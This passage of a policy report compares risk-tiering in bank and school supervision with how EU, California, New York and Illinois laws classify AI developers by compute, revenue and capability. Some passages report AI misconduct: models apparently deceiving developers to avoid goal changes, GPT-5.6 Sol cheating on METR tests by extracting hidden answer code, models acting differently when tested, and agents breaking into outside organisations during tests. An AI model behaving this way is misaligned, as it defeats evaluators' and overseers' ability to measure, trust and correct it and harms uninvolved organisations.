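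Gloster and Bailey still disagree about the remedy. Bailey says the FCA needed a large programme to change its culture and systems, which came too late for these investors. Gloster told the committee that specific changes could have fixed the defects sooner, and that the larger programme was not addressing them. The FCA had known since July 2016 that something was wrong with its low tier. It published a report by consultants it had hired to review that part of its supervision. They found that it had not fully achieved some of its main objectives, and that teams shared information mostly through informal contacts, which left key staff out of discussions about risk.

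### Five causes, and what better tiering would cure

Mistakes in five areas recur in these cases. The table gives the clearest example of each.

| Cause | Clearest example | Would better tiering have cured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong indicator | Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity strong despite its concentrated deposits | Yes, if the regulator had chosen the right indicator beforehand |
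| Stale rating | Outstanding schools kept their grades for more than 13 years on average | Yes |
| Slow transfer | The Federal Reserve assembled a new team after the bank had crossed $100 billion | Yes |
| Warnings unread | Call-handlers did not pass on allegations about London Capital & Finance | Partly |
| Known problems not acted on | Officials were still drafting an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank when it failed | No |

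Stale ratings are the easiest problem to fix. Ofsted could have inspected a small random sample of exempt schools every year. If 21 per cent of exempt schools were below good, 100 visits would have found about 21 of them, enough to show within a year or two that the exemption was hiding serious problems. Yearly results from random visits would also have shown whether the schools had declined or the standards had changed.

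Correcting a wrong indicator is harder than it looks after a failure, when Northern Rock's funding, Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and London Capital & Finance's commission seem obvious warning signs. A regulator has to choose its indicators beforehand and apply them to every firm. If an indicator flagged 5 per cent of the FCA's 60,000 firms, 3,000 of them would need a closer look. The better indicators are therefore those that few sound firms would trigger. London Capital & Finance, for example, earned nothing from the activities it was authorised to carry out. After it collapsed, the FCA began checking for firms with no regulated income in the past year, since some may want authorisation only to look respectable. The check uses data the FCA can easily collect, and it covers the part of a firm's business that was left out of the old tiering.

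Supervisors could have transferred Silicon Valley Bank faster under the rules for changing tier described earlier, because they could see it approaching $100 billion. If the bank had moved three years sooner and supervisors had worked at the same pace, they would have reported its liquidity weaknesses in November 2018 and lowered its management rating in August 2019. The bank would then have had to improve before its deposits surged in the pandemic. This assumes that the weaknesses already existed in 2018, which is uncertain, and that supervisors would have used the extra time to make the bank fix them, which they might not have done.

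A tiering system can require a review of a firm's tier whenever someone alleges fraud, but it can't make a call-handler recognise the allegation or make the advertising team tell the licensing team what it knows. After Gloster's report, the FCA told call-handlers to pass on allegations about any authorised firm, whether or not they concerned regulated business. It had already started to assign every firm to a group with a responsible team, and to require supervisors to consider a firm's whole regulatory history when they score a new event. These changes gave staff a team to send warnings to, which matters most in the low tier, where no supervisor knows the firm well enough to notice that something is odd.

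When officials already know about a problem, moving the firm to a higher tier gives them more information but doesn't make them use it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, and supervisors had made 24 of them after the month in which it joined the large-bank portfolio. Close supervision found many faults, but the supervisors lacked a deadline after which the bank would face consequences, and confidence that their superiors would support them. On a smaller scale, the auditors criticised Northern Rock's supervisors for a similar failure to follow up a weakness in its business model.

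The bank and investment firm cases are evidence of how under-classification does harm, but they can't show how often it does, because investigators study the banks that fail and rarely those that survive with equally little supervision. The schools are a partial exception, since Ofsted planned to inspect all of them by July 2025.

The causes can reinforce one another, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. The old team's satisfactory ratings first kept supervision light and then made the new team reluctant to issue a poor one. The new team treated a recent rating as evidence about the bank, although the examiners who issued it had spent fewer hours there as the bank grew. When a firm moves to a higher tier, the regulator can avoid this by having the new team rate it from scratch, without having to prove the previous rating wrong.

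## How current laws sort AI developers by compute, capability and revenue

Bank supervisors can draw on decades of accounts and earlier failures when they choose measures of risk. Lawmakers have much less evidence for sorting AI developers, and have mostly settled on three measures. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The second is capability, meaning what the model can do, such as help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. The third is company size, usually measured by revenue. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois combine these measures in different ways.

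### Counting training compute

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the first main stage, the developer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next one. The usual estimate of the work involved is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

To make a prediction, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

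Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 294 billion operations. Pre-training would reach 10^25 FLOP, the line in EU law, at

10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion) ≈ 34 trillion tokens.

The American state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the same model would reach at about 340 trillion training tokens. Which side of either threshold a model is on can't be determined from its parameter count alone, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens.

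A developer can also estimate its compute from its hardware. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and it runs them at 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in 289 days. The developer can make this estimate before it starts because it knows roughly how many chips and days it will use.

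The six-times formula omits some of the arithmetic needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. It also omits all training after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many trial answers and the developer rewards the good ones. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry observers who put this later training at 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and many expected the share to grow. If they are right, a model with 49 billion active parameters would reach a total of 10^25 operations after only 27 to 31 trillion tokens of pre-training. The formula also excludes the compute used to run the finished model, although a model given longer to work on a question often gives a better answer.

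Lawmakers have to decide which compute counts toward a threshold. California's law includes later training but doesn't mention the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other awkward cases, such as whether repeated work should count twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. Two states could set the same threshold but answer that question differently, and one state's law could then cover a model that the other's doesn't.

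### The EU's two tiers

The EU AI Act has separate rules for risky uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and for general-purpose models. It divides general-purpose models into two tiers. In the lower tier, a provider (roughly, the company that puts a model on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Guidance from the European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

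The EU AI Act's upper tier for general-purpose models covers those with "systemic risk". The main legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). The provider must also protect the model against theft and tampering.

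A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute test or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, for example because most of the compute was spent on a narrow skill. The provider has to make the case, which is sensible because it knows the model best, and the Commission can reject the argument.

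The Commission can also put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the upper tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP if it performed as well as the leading models and had 15,000 business users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

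This arrangement resembles the Federal Reserve's BETR programme, in which a formula produces a provisional tier that an examiner can raise or lower. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure as technology develops, without a new Act.

The duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

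### The American state laws

The 10^26 compute threshold is older than the state laws that now use it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, and Schuett and colleagues noted that no system at the time was advanced enough to be covered. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which used the same threshold and, after an amendment, added a second one of $100 million in training costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that most supporters saw the compute threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

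A year later California enacted a lighter law, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws, defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A small laboratory that belongs to a large retailer can therefore be a large frontier developer. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue in 2026 that passes $500 million in March 2027 will not become a large one until January 2028.

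New York and Illinois have adopted the same two tests, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A developer should therefore be in the same tier in all three states.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered | No model above 10^26 operations | None under these laws |
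| Frontier developer | At least one model above 10^26 | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments for each new model, and report to officials on risks from using models inside the company |

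All three laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

Capability matters mainly in the safety framework, where a large frontier developer must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds. Developers set the capability thresholds themselves. One might require stronger safeguards when a model can help a biology graduate make a known virus, while another might wait until the model can help design a new one. Both would comply as long as they published their frameworks and followed them.

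The civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers, so the lower tier's duties are also weaker than they look. A developer with one very large model and $300 million in revenue must report a critical safety incident, but it isn't subject to these penalties if it doesn't. In California and Illinois, frontier developers of any size must also protect employees who raise safety concerns.

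The main differences between the states are in timing and enforcement:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Time to report most critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Every year, plus a share of the agency's costs |
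| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

All three states allow only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's law changed considerably before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* describes New York's required frameworks and transparency reports as now identical to California's. The laws still differ slightly, as New York requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", and its officials must approve any alternative to quarterly reports on internal use. In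 California, developers can choose another reasonable schedule and need only inform officials.

Lawyers disagree about how much the differences matter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The laws use the same tests to decide a developer's tier, so "standard" is the better description for that purpose. "Patchwork" may be more apt for compliance work, since deadlines differ and only one state requires an audit.

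Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws can apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, even if the developer is based elsewhere. It also reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more models each year without any change in the law, just as a fixed dollar limit covers more banks. The number of developers covered will grow more slowly, because one company can train many models, and the revenue test will keep some newcomers out of the top tier.

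### Who checks the developers' frameworks

California and New York both considered compulsory audits, but neither enacted them. One version of the California bill, described by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025) listed a yearly independent audit among the New York law's duties, but the final text does not require one.

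Illinois went further by requiring a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the other two states have no comparable requirement. Under the version that the Illinois Senate passed, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies.

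The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has fallen short and how well its internal controls work. This would catch a developer that promised to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge and then skipped the tests. It is less likely to catch one that set its danger threshold too high and followed it, because the audit checks compliance with the law, which lets developers set their own thresholds. The developer must publish the report within 30 days but can redact trade secrets and security details. Under the Senate's text, officials would also receive a redacted copy.

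Schuett and colleagues proposed a similar division of work in 2024. They wanted lawmakers to begin with broad principles, because developers were best placed to invent safety practices and regulators had limited expertise. They added that regulators and outside experts should closely oversee how developers applied those principles. The three state laws leave most of the detail to developers, as Schuett and colleagues recommended, but only Illinois requires regular outside checks. According to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*, starting with light rules based on structured transparency can build the evidence needed for later regulation without stopping a useful technology from developing.

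### The case for using compute

Supporters of compute tests value them mainly because they can be applied early. According to the EU Act's introductory text, training takes a lot of planning, including the allocation of computing power, so a provider can know before training ends whether its model will exceed the threshold. Training with more compute has also generally produced more capable models. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute test leaves out most small companies and universities without a special exemption.

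California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions of the two tiers every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well, but outsiders can verify a developer's compute only if they can see its records or make a good estimate from its chips and electricity use.

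Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies, but they argue that compute has become a worse one. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99 per cent of a model's training compute and largely determined its abilities. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, including giving them more time to work on each question. The 10^26 threshold dates from the earlier period, and although it is still easy to apply, the reasons for choosing it are now weaker.

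### The case for testing capability

A capability test measures something much closer to the harm than compute is. Suppose one developer trains a small model on detailed virus research and another trains a model ten times as large on novels and news. The small model may be far more useful to a terrorist, and a test of biological knowledge could show this when a compute count would not. Capability tests can also show which safeguards a model needs. A model that is good at hacking may need limits on who can use it for hacking, but no special controls on biology.

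Sorting developers by capability is difficult partly because they learn what a model can do only during or after training, and some risks arise before training ends. Experts also disagree about what to measure. In some experiments, for example, models have appeared to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but researchers dispute whether the same models would do this in ordinary use.

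Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if a law applied only to developers that had found dangerous capabilities, a developer could avoid it by not testing for them. This is a strong argument against using capability as the only criterion for placing developers in a tier. It is weaker against the current laws, which mostly use compute to decide who must assess their models and capability to decide what happens next. However, a large developer under the state laws still has some reason to choose tests that its models are unlikely to fail.

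### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers instead of individual models. They note that regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. In banking, regulators supervise the whole company because its products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because a widely used model needs constant monitoring and a mistake in one system can spread to others.

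Some risks have little to do with any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together, though each might pass a separate assessment. For example, one might be good at carrying out long tasks but lack secret information about biological weapons, while a weaker model has that information but can't act on it.

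One test, proposed as an example, would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Its proponents expect it to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. When they proposed it, they counted five to ten such companies in the United States. Regulators could also require a company to report major new capabilities at regular intervals, without having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

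A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would be obvious among so few firms, and that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. They are much less confident about dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. They accept that if such models became common, rules for the largest developers would not be enough, and say they have no very good answer. California's legislature acknowledged the same gap, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

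The states' revenue test also measures the company, but it does a different job. California's law describes its purpose as identifying "well-resourced" developers, so it mainly measures who can afford the extra duties. Research spending is a closer measure of how much advanced AI work a company does. The two can give opposite results:

| Hypothetical company with one model above 10^26 | Large under the state laws? | Covered by the $1 billion example? |
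|---|---|---|
| Earns $100 million and spends $2 billion on advanced AI research | No | Yes |
| Earns $10 billion and spends $300 million on advanced AI research | Yes | No |

The first company is probably the greater concern, but the second could more easily afford to comply. A legislature that cares about both could place a company in the top tier if it meets either test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also accept a mixed approach as a sensible intermediate step, in which a developer that crosses a compute threshold takes on duties covering its wider activities. The state laws partly do this, since a large developer's framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the use of models inside the company.

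### Tiered duties without tiered attention

All four laws set developers' duties by tier, but none allocates supervision by tier the way bank regulators do, with planned hours, regular examinations or a named supervisor for firms in the top tier.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from frontier developers of every size and must review all of them. It also receives large developers' summaries of internal risks. But the law gives it no power to inspect developers or question their staff, and only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties. Illinois relies on private auditors for regular checks, and how much work they do will depend partly on what developers agree to pay for.

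New York has come closer than any other state to creating a supervisor for AI developers. Its new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Large developers fund the office, which can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could use these powers to ask some developers for more information than others, though the law doesn't require it to examine any of them.

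The European Commission can obtain non-public information and has discretion over how to respond, which are the two elements of supervision as Wills defines it. One of its grounds for testing a model, investigating systemic risk, applies only to upper-tier models. The EU's tiers can therefore affect how much attention the Commission gives a provider as well as the provider's duties, but the Act doesn't say how often the Commission should examine a model or how many staff it should assign to each provider.

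The European Commission can also move a model into a higher tier. If California officials became worried about a developer whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, they would have to ask the legislature to change the definition in SB 53 to cover it.

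## Why an AI developer can end up in the wrong tier

Every measure in the AI laws can put a developer in the wrong tier. Training compute can make a capable model look minor and an outdated one look dangerous. Capability tests are closer to the harm lawmakers care about, but their results can vary widely depending on how testers score them. All of these figures can also go out of date within months.

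### When compute understates capability

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, beat the company's earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, but probably took less compute to train. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, attributes this to better methods of training a model after pre-training.

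Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it. They then learned to get much more out of the later stage, partly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, so an equally capable model would take about a ninth of the compute to train. The estimate is based on limited data, and the saving depends on which test is used to measure performance.

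Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Eight points on the index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later. The table lists some scores alongside estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the US states' line (10^26)? |
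|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about ten points more than GPT-4.5 with roughly one sixty-fifth of the compute. It falls below both legal thresholds, although the European Commission could still designate it for the higher tier.

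On these estimates, GPT-5 is also below the states' threshold of 10^26. This doesn't change OpenAI's classification, because the states classify developers and GPT-4.5 had already crossed the threshold. But a new company whose only model matched GPT-5 would have no duties under the three state laws. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and the model would reach the threshold if the true figure were only 1.5 times as high. A regulator with access to the training records could determine the true figure.

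A developer can also save compute by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then 5 × 10^24 to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model is below both thresholds unless the large model's training also counts, which would put it above both. Epoch AI raises the same problem but does not resolve it. If the large model belongs to another company, the developer of the small one may not know how much compute went into it.

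Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when someone uses it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and the user can tell when one has worked, 50 attempts give a 92 per cent chance of a solution, with no extra training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore recommends including the computation done during use in any measure of a model's performance.

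It is less clear how far computation during use can replace computation during training. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that needs 10^26 operations of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another that does more computation during use, but he doesn't measure this. Counting computation during use toward a legal threshold would also be awkward, because one customer may run a model for a second and another for a day. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the EU's wording, which refers to computation used for training, would have to be interpreted very broadly to cover it.

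A specialised model stays out of the upper tier, however dangerous it is, if the Commission doesn't accept that it is general-purpose. ESM3, a biology model that works with proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it for the upper tier, partly because of the type of data it takes in and produces. The Commission would first have to accept that a model for one branch of science is general-purpose.

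### Developers just behind the leaders

Many models that get good results from little compute are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

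If a leading developer's model crosses a dangerous level of capability in January, an open-weight model may therefore cross it by May, or by August if the capability is hacking. The company behind the open-weight model may have modest compute and little revenue. A regulator that discovers the capability later can move the company to a higher tier, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. With most firms, a regulator that corrects a tier that was too low can at least prevent further harm from the same source.

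Combining measures can make such misses more common. The upper tier in the three states covers only developers that pass both the compute test and the revenue test. Suppose each test by itself recognises 80 per cent of the dangerous developers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for entering the upper tier | Dangerous developers caught | Others wrongly flagged |
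|---|---|---|
| Must pass both tests | 64% | 1% |
| Must pass at least one | 96% | 19% |

The errors are probably not independent, since a young company with an efficient model may be small on both measures. In that case even the more generous rule would catch fewer than 96 per cent.

### When compute overstates risk

GPT-4 was the most capable model available when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Two years later, Google released Gemma 3 27B, which scored five points higher than GPT-4 on the index and was trained with about a ninth of the compute. Of the two, only GPT-4 is above the EU's compute threshold.

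A model that could help someone plan an attack in 2023 still can, even if better models now exist. But once people can download an equally capable model for free, close supervision of the old one prevents very little harm. In the earlier cut-off formula, the developer's r (the share of failures that close supervision would prevent) has fallen almost to zero, and counting compute doesn't reveal that drop.

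A large model can also disappoint from the start. GPT-4.5 was the largest model in OpenAI's series, but Josh You, a data analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. There is stronger evidence that compute grew more slowly for most of the best models than it had for the largest ones. The compute behind the largest models was growing fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over two and a half years. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI.

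Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model, mostly on repetitive records of customer calls. The model summarises calls well and does everything else badly. The company is still a frontier developer under the three state laws, and if its revenue is high enough, it must also assess catastrophic risks that its model can hardly pose. Because the definition covers any company that has trained such a model, the company would apparently remain a frontier developer even if it never trained another.

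### How imprecise capability tests are

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces one of the best-known measures of their capability, the 50 per cent time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

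| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. If a regulator set a threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it on the first estimate and above it on the other two. The first estimate also put the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

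METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It nevertheless judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. A regulator could also base its decision on several kinds of evidence, but it would then be relying partly on figures from the company it was trying to classify.

How to score cheating also depends on the risk being assessed. A model that hacks a programming test to find the answer has failed at programming, but it has shown some hacking skill, which a regulator worried about hacking should not ignore. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

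Even a precise time horizon can be hard to interpret. METR's method treats each tenfold increase in task length as an equal increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and re-analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that took two minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. If a regulator started a new tier at every tenfold increase, the tiers would cover very unequal ranges of difficulty.

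The tests may also overstate what models can do in ordinary work, because testers prefer tasks with answers they can check. In November METR published results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests designed by models useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

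Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's tests suggest. He also argues that task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on those tests predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail. If he is right, a regulator that relied on test scores would place some developers in too high a tier. But he is writing about research and office work, which is messy. An attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't, so the tests could be a better guide to hacking than to research.

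### What developers report about themselves

When outsiders can't measure capability well, a regulator depends more on the developer's own assessment. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems doing AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

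Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work can differ widely from other measures of a company's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. After an investigation from 12 August to 29 October, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures measure different things, since one person can work much faster while the whole company still waits for a training run to finish. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A regulator that used them to choose a tier would greatly overestimate the company's progress.

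Another problem is that outside reviewers with good access can't always publish what they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the full details would show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. His reason is serious, but a regulator with no right to the original evidence has to rely on METR's judgement.

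### Risks before release and outside the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. A model can therefore do harm before it has any customers, including to organisations that have no connection with its developer.

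A tier based on released models would miss this risk. A developer with no products on sale would have no users, no revenue from the model and no public test scores, so it would look like a firm that had not started business. The state laws avoid part of this problem because they apply as soon as a developer starts a large enough training run. But their revenue test could still keep a developer with a dangerous model and no sales in the lower tier.

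METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much is missed by looking only at released models. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had estimated publicly that its progress had become 1.7 times as fast. METR's figure on the same type of index was 1.9, because it included the unreleased models. The difference is small, and METR's 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the lower figure. But a single unreleased model could matter much more than this average suggests if it could do something dangerous that no public model could.

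METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of it to Anthropic's researchers using AI in their own work, though it was much less sure of the exact share. A regulator that tracked only compute would have missed the acceleration.

Risk can also increase after a model leaves its developer. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Another company that downloads a model trained with 10^25 operations may therefore need fewer than 10^23 to remove its safeguards. The original developer may be in the right tier for the model it released, while the company that made the model dangerous is in no tier. Other companies can also make a model more capable without any training by giving it a memory and access to software tools.

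### How quickly a tier goes out of date

Even a correct tier may not stay correct for long. On METR's original measure, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America. The growth between two reviews is

growth = 2^(months between reviews ÷ months to double).

If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold (2^(12 ÷ 4)) between annual reviews. A developer whose model could complete ten-hour tasks at one review would have a model that could complete 80-hour tasks by the next. With quarterly reviews, the length would grow about 1.7-fold (2^(3 ÷ 4)), from ten hours to 17.

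| Time between reviews | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |

The last column allows for Naam's argument that progress in real work is slower. Even at that slower pace, task length would nearly triple between annual reviews. For comparison, supervisors fell behind Silicon Valley Bank's rapid growth even though it was visible in the bank's accounts.

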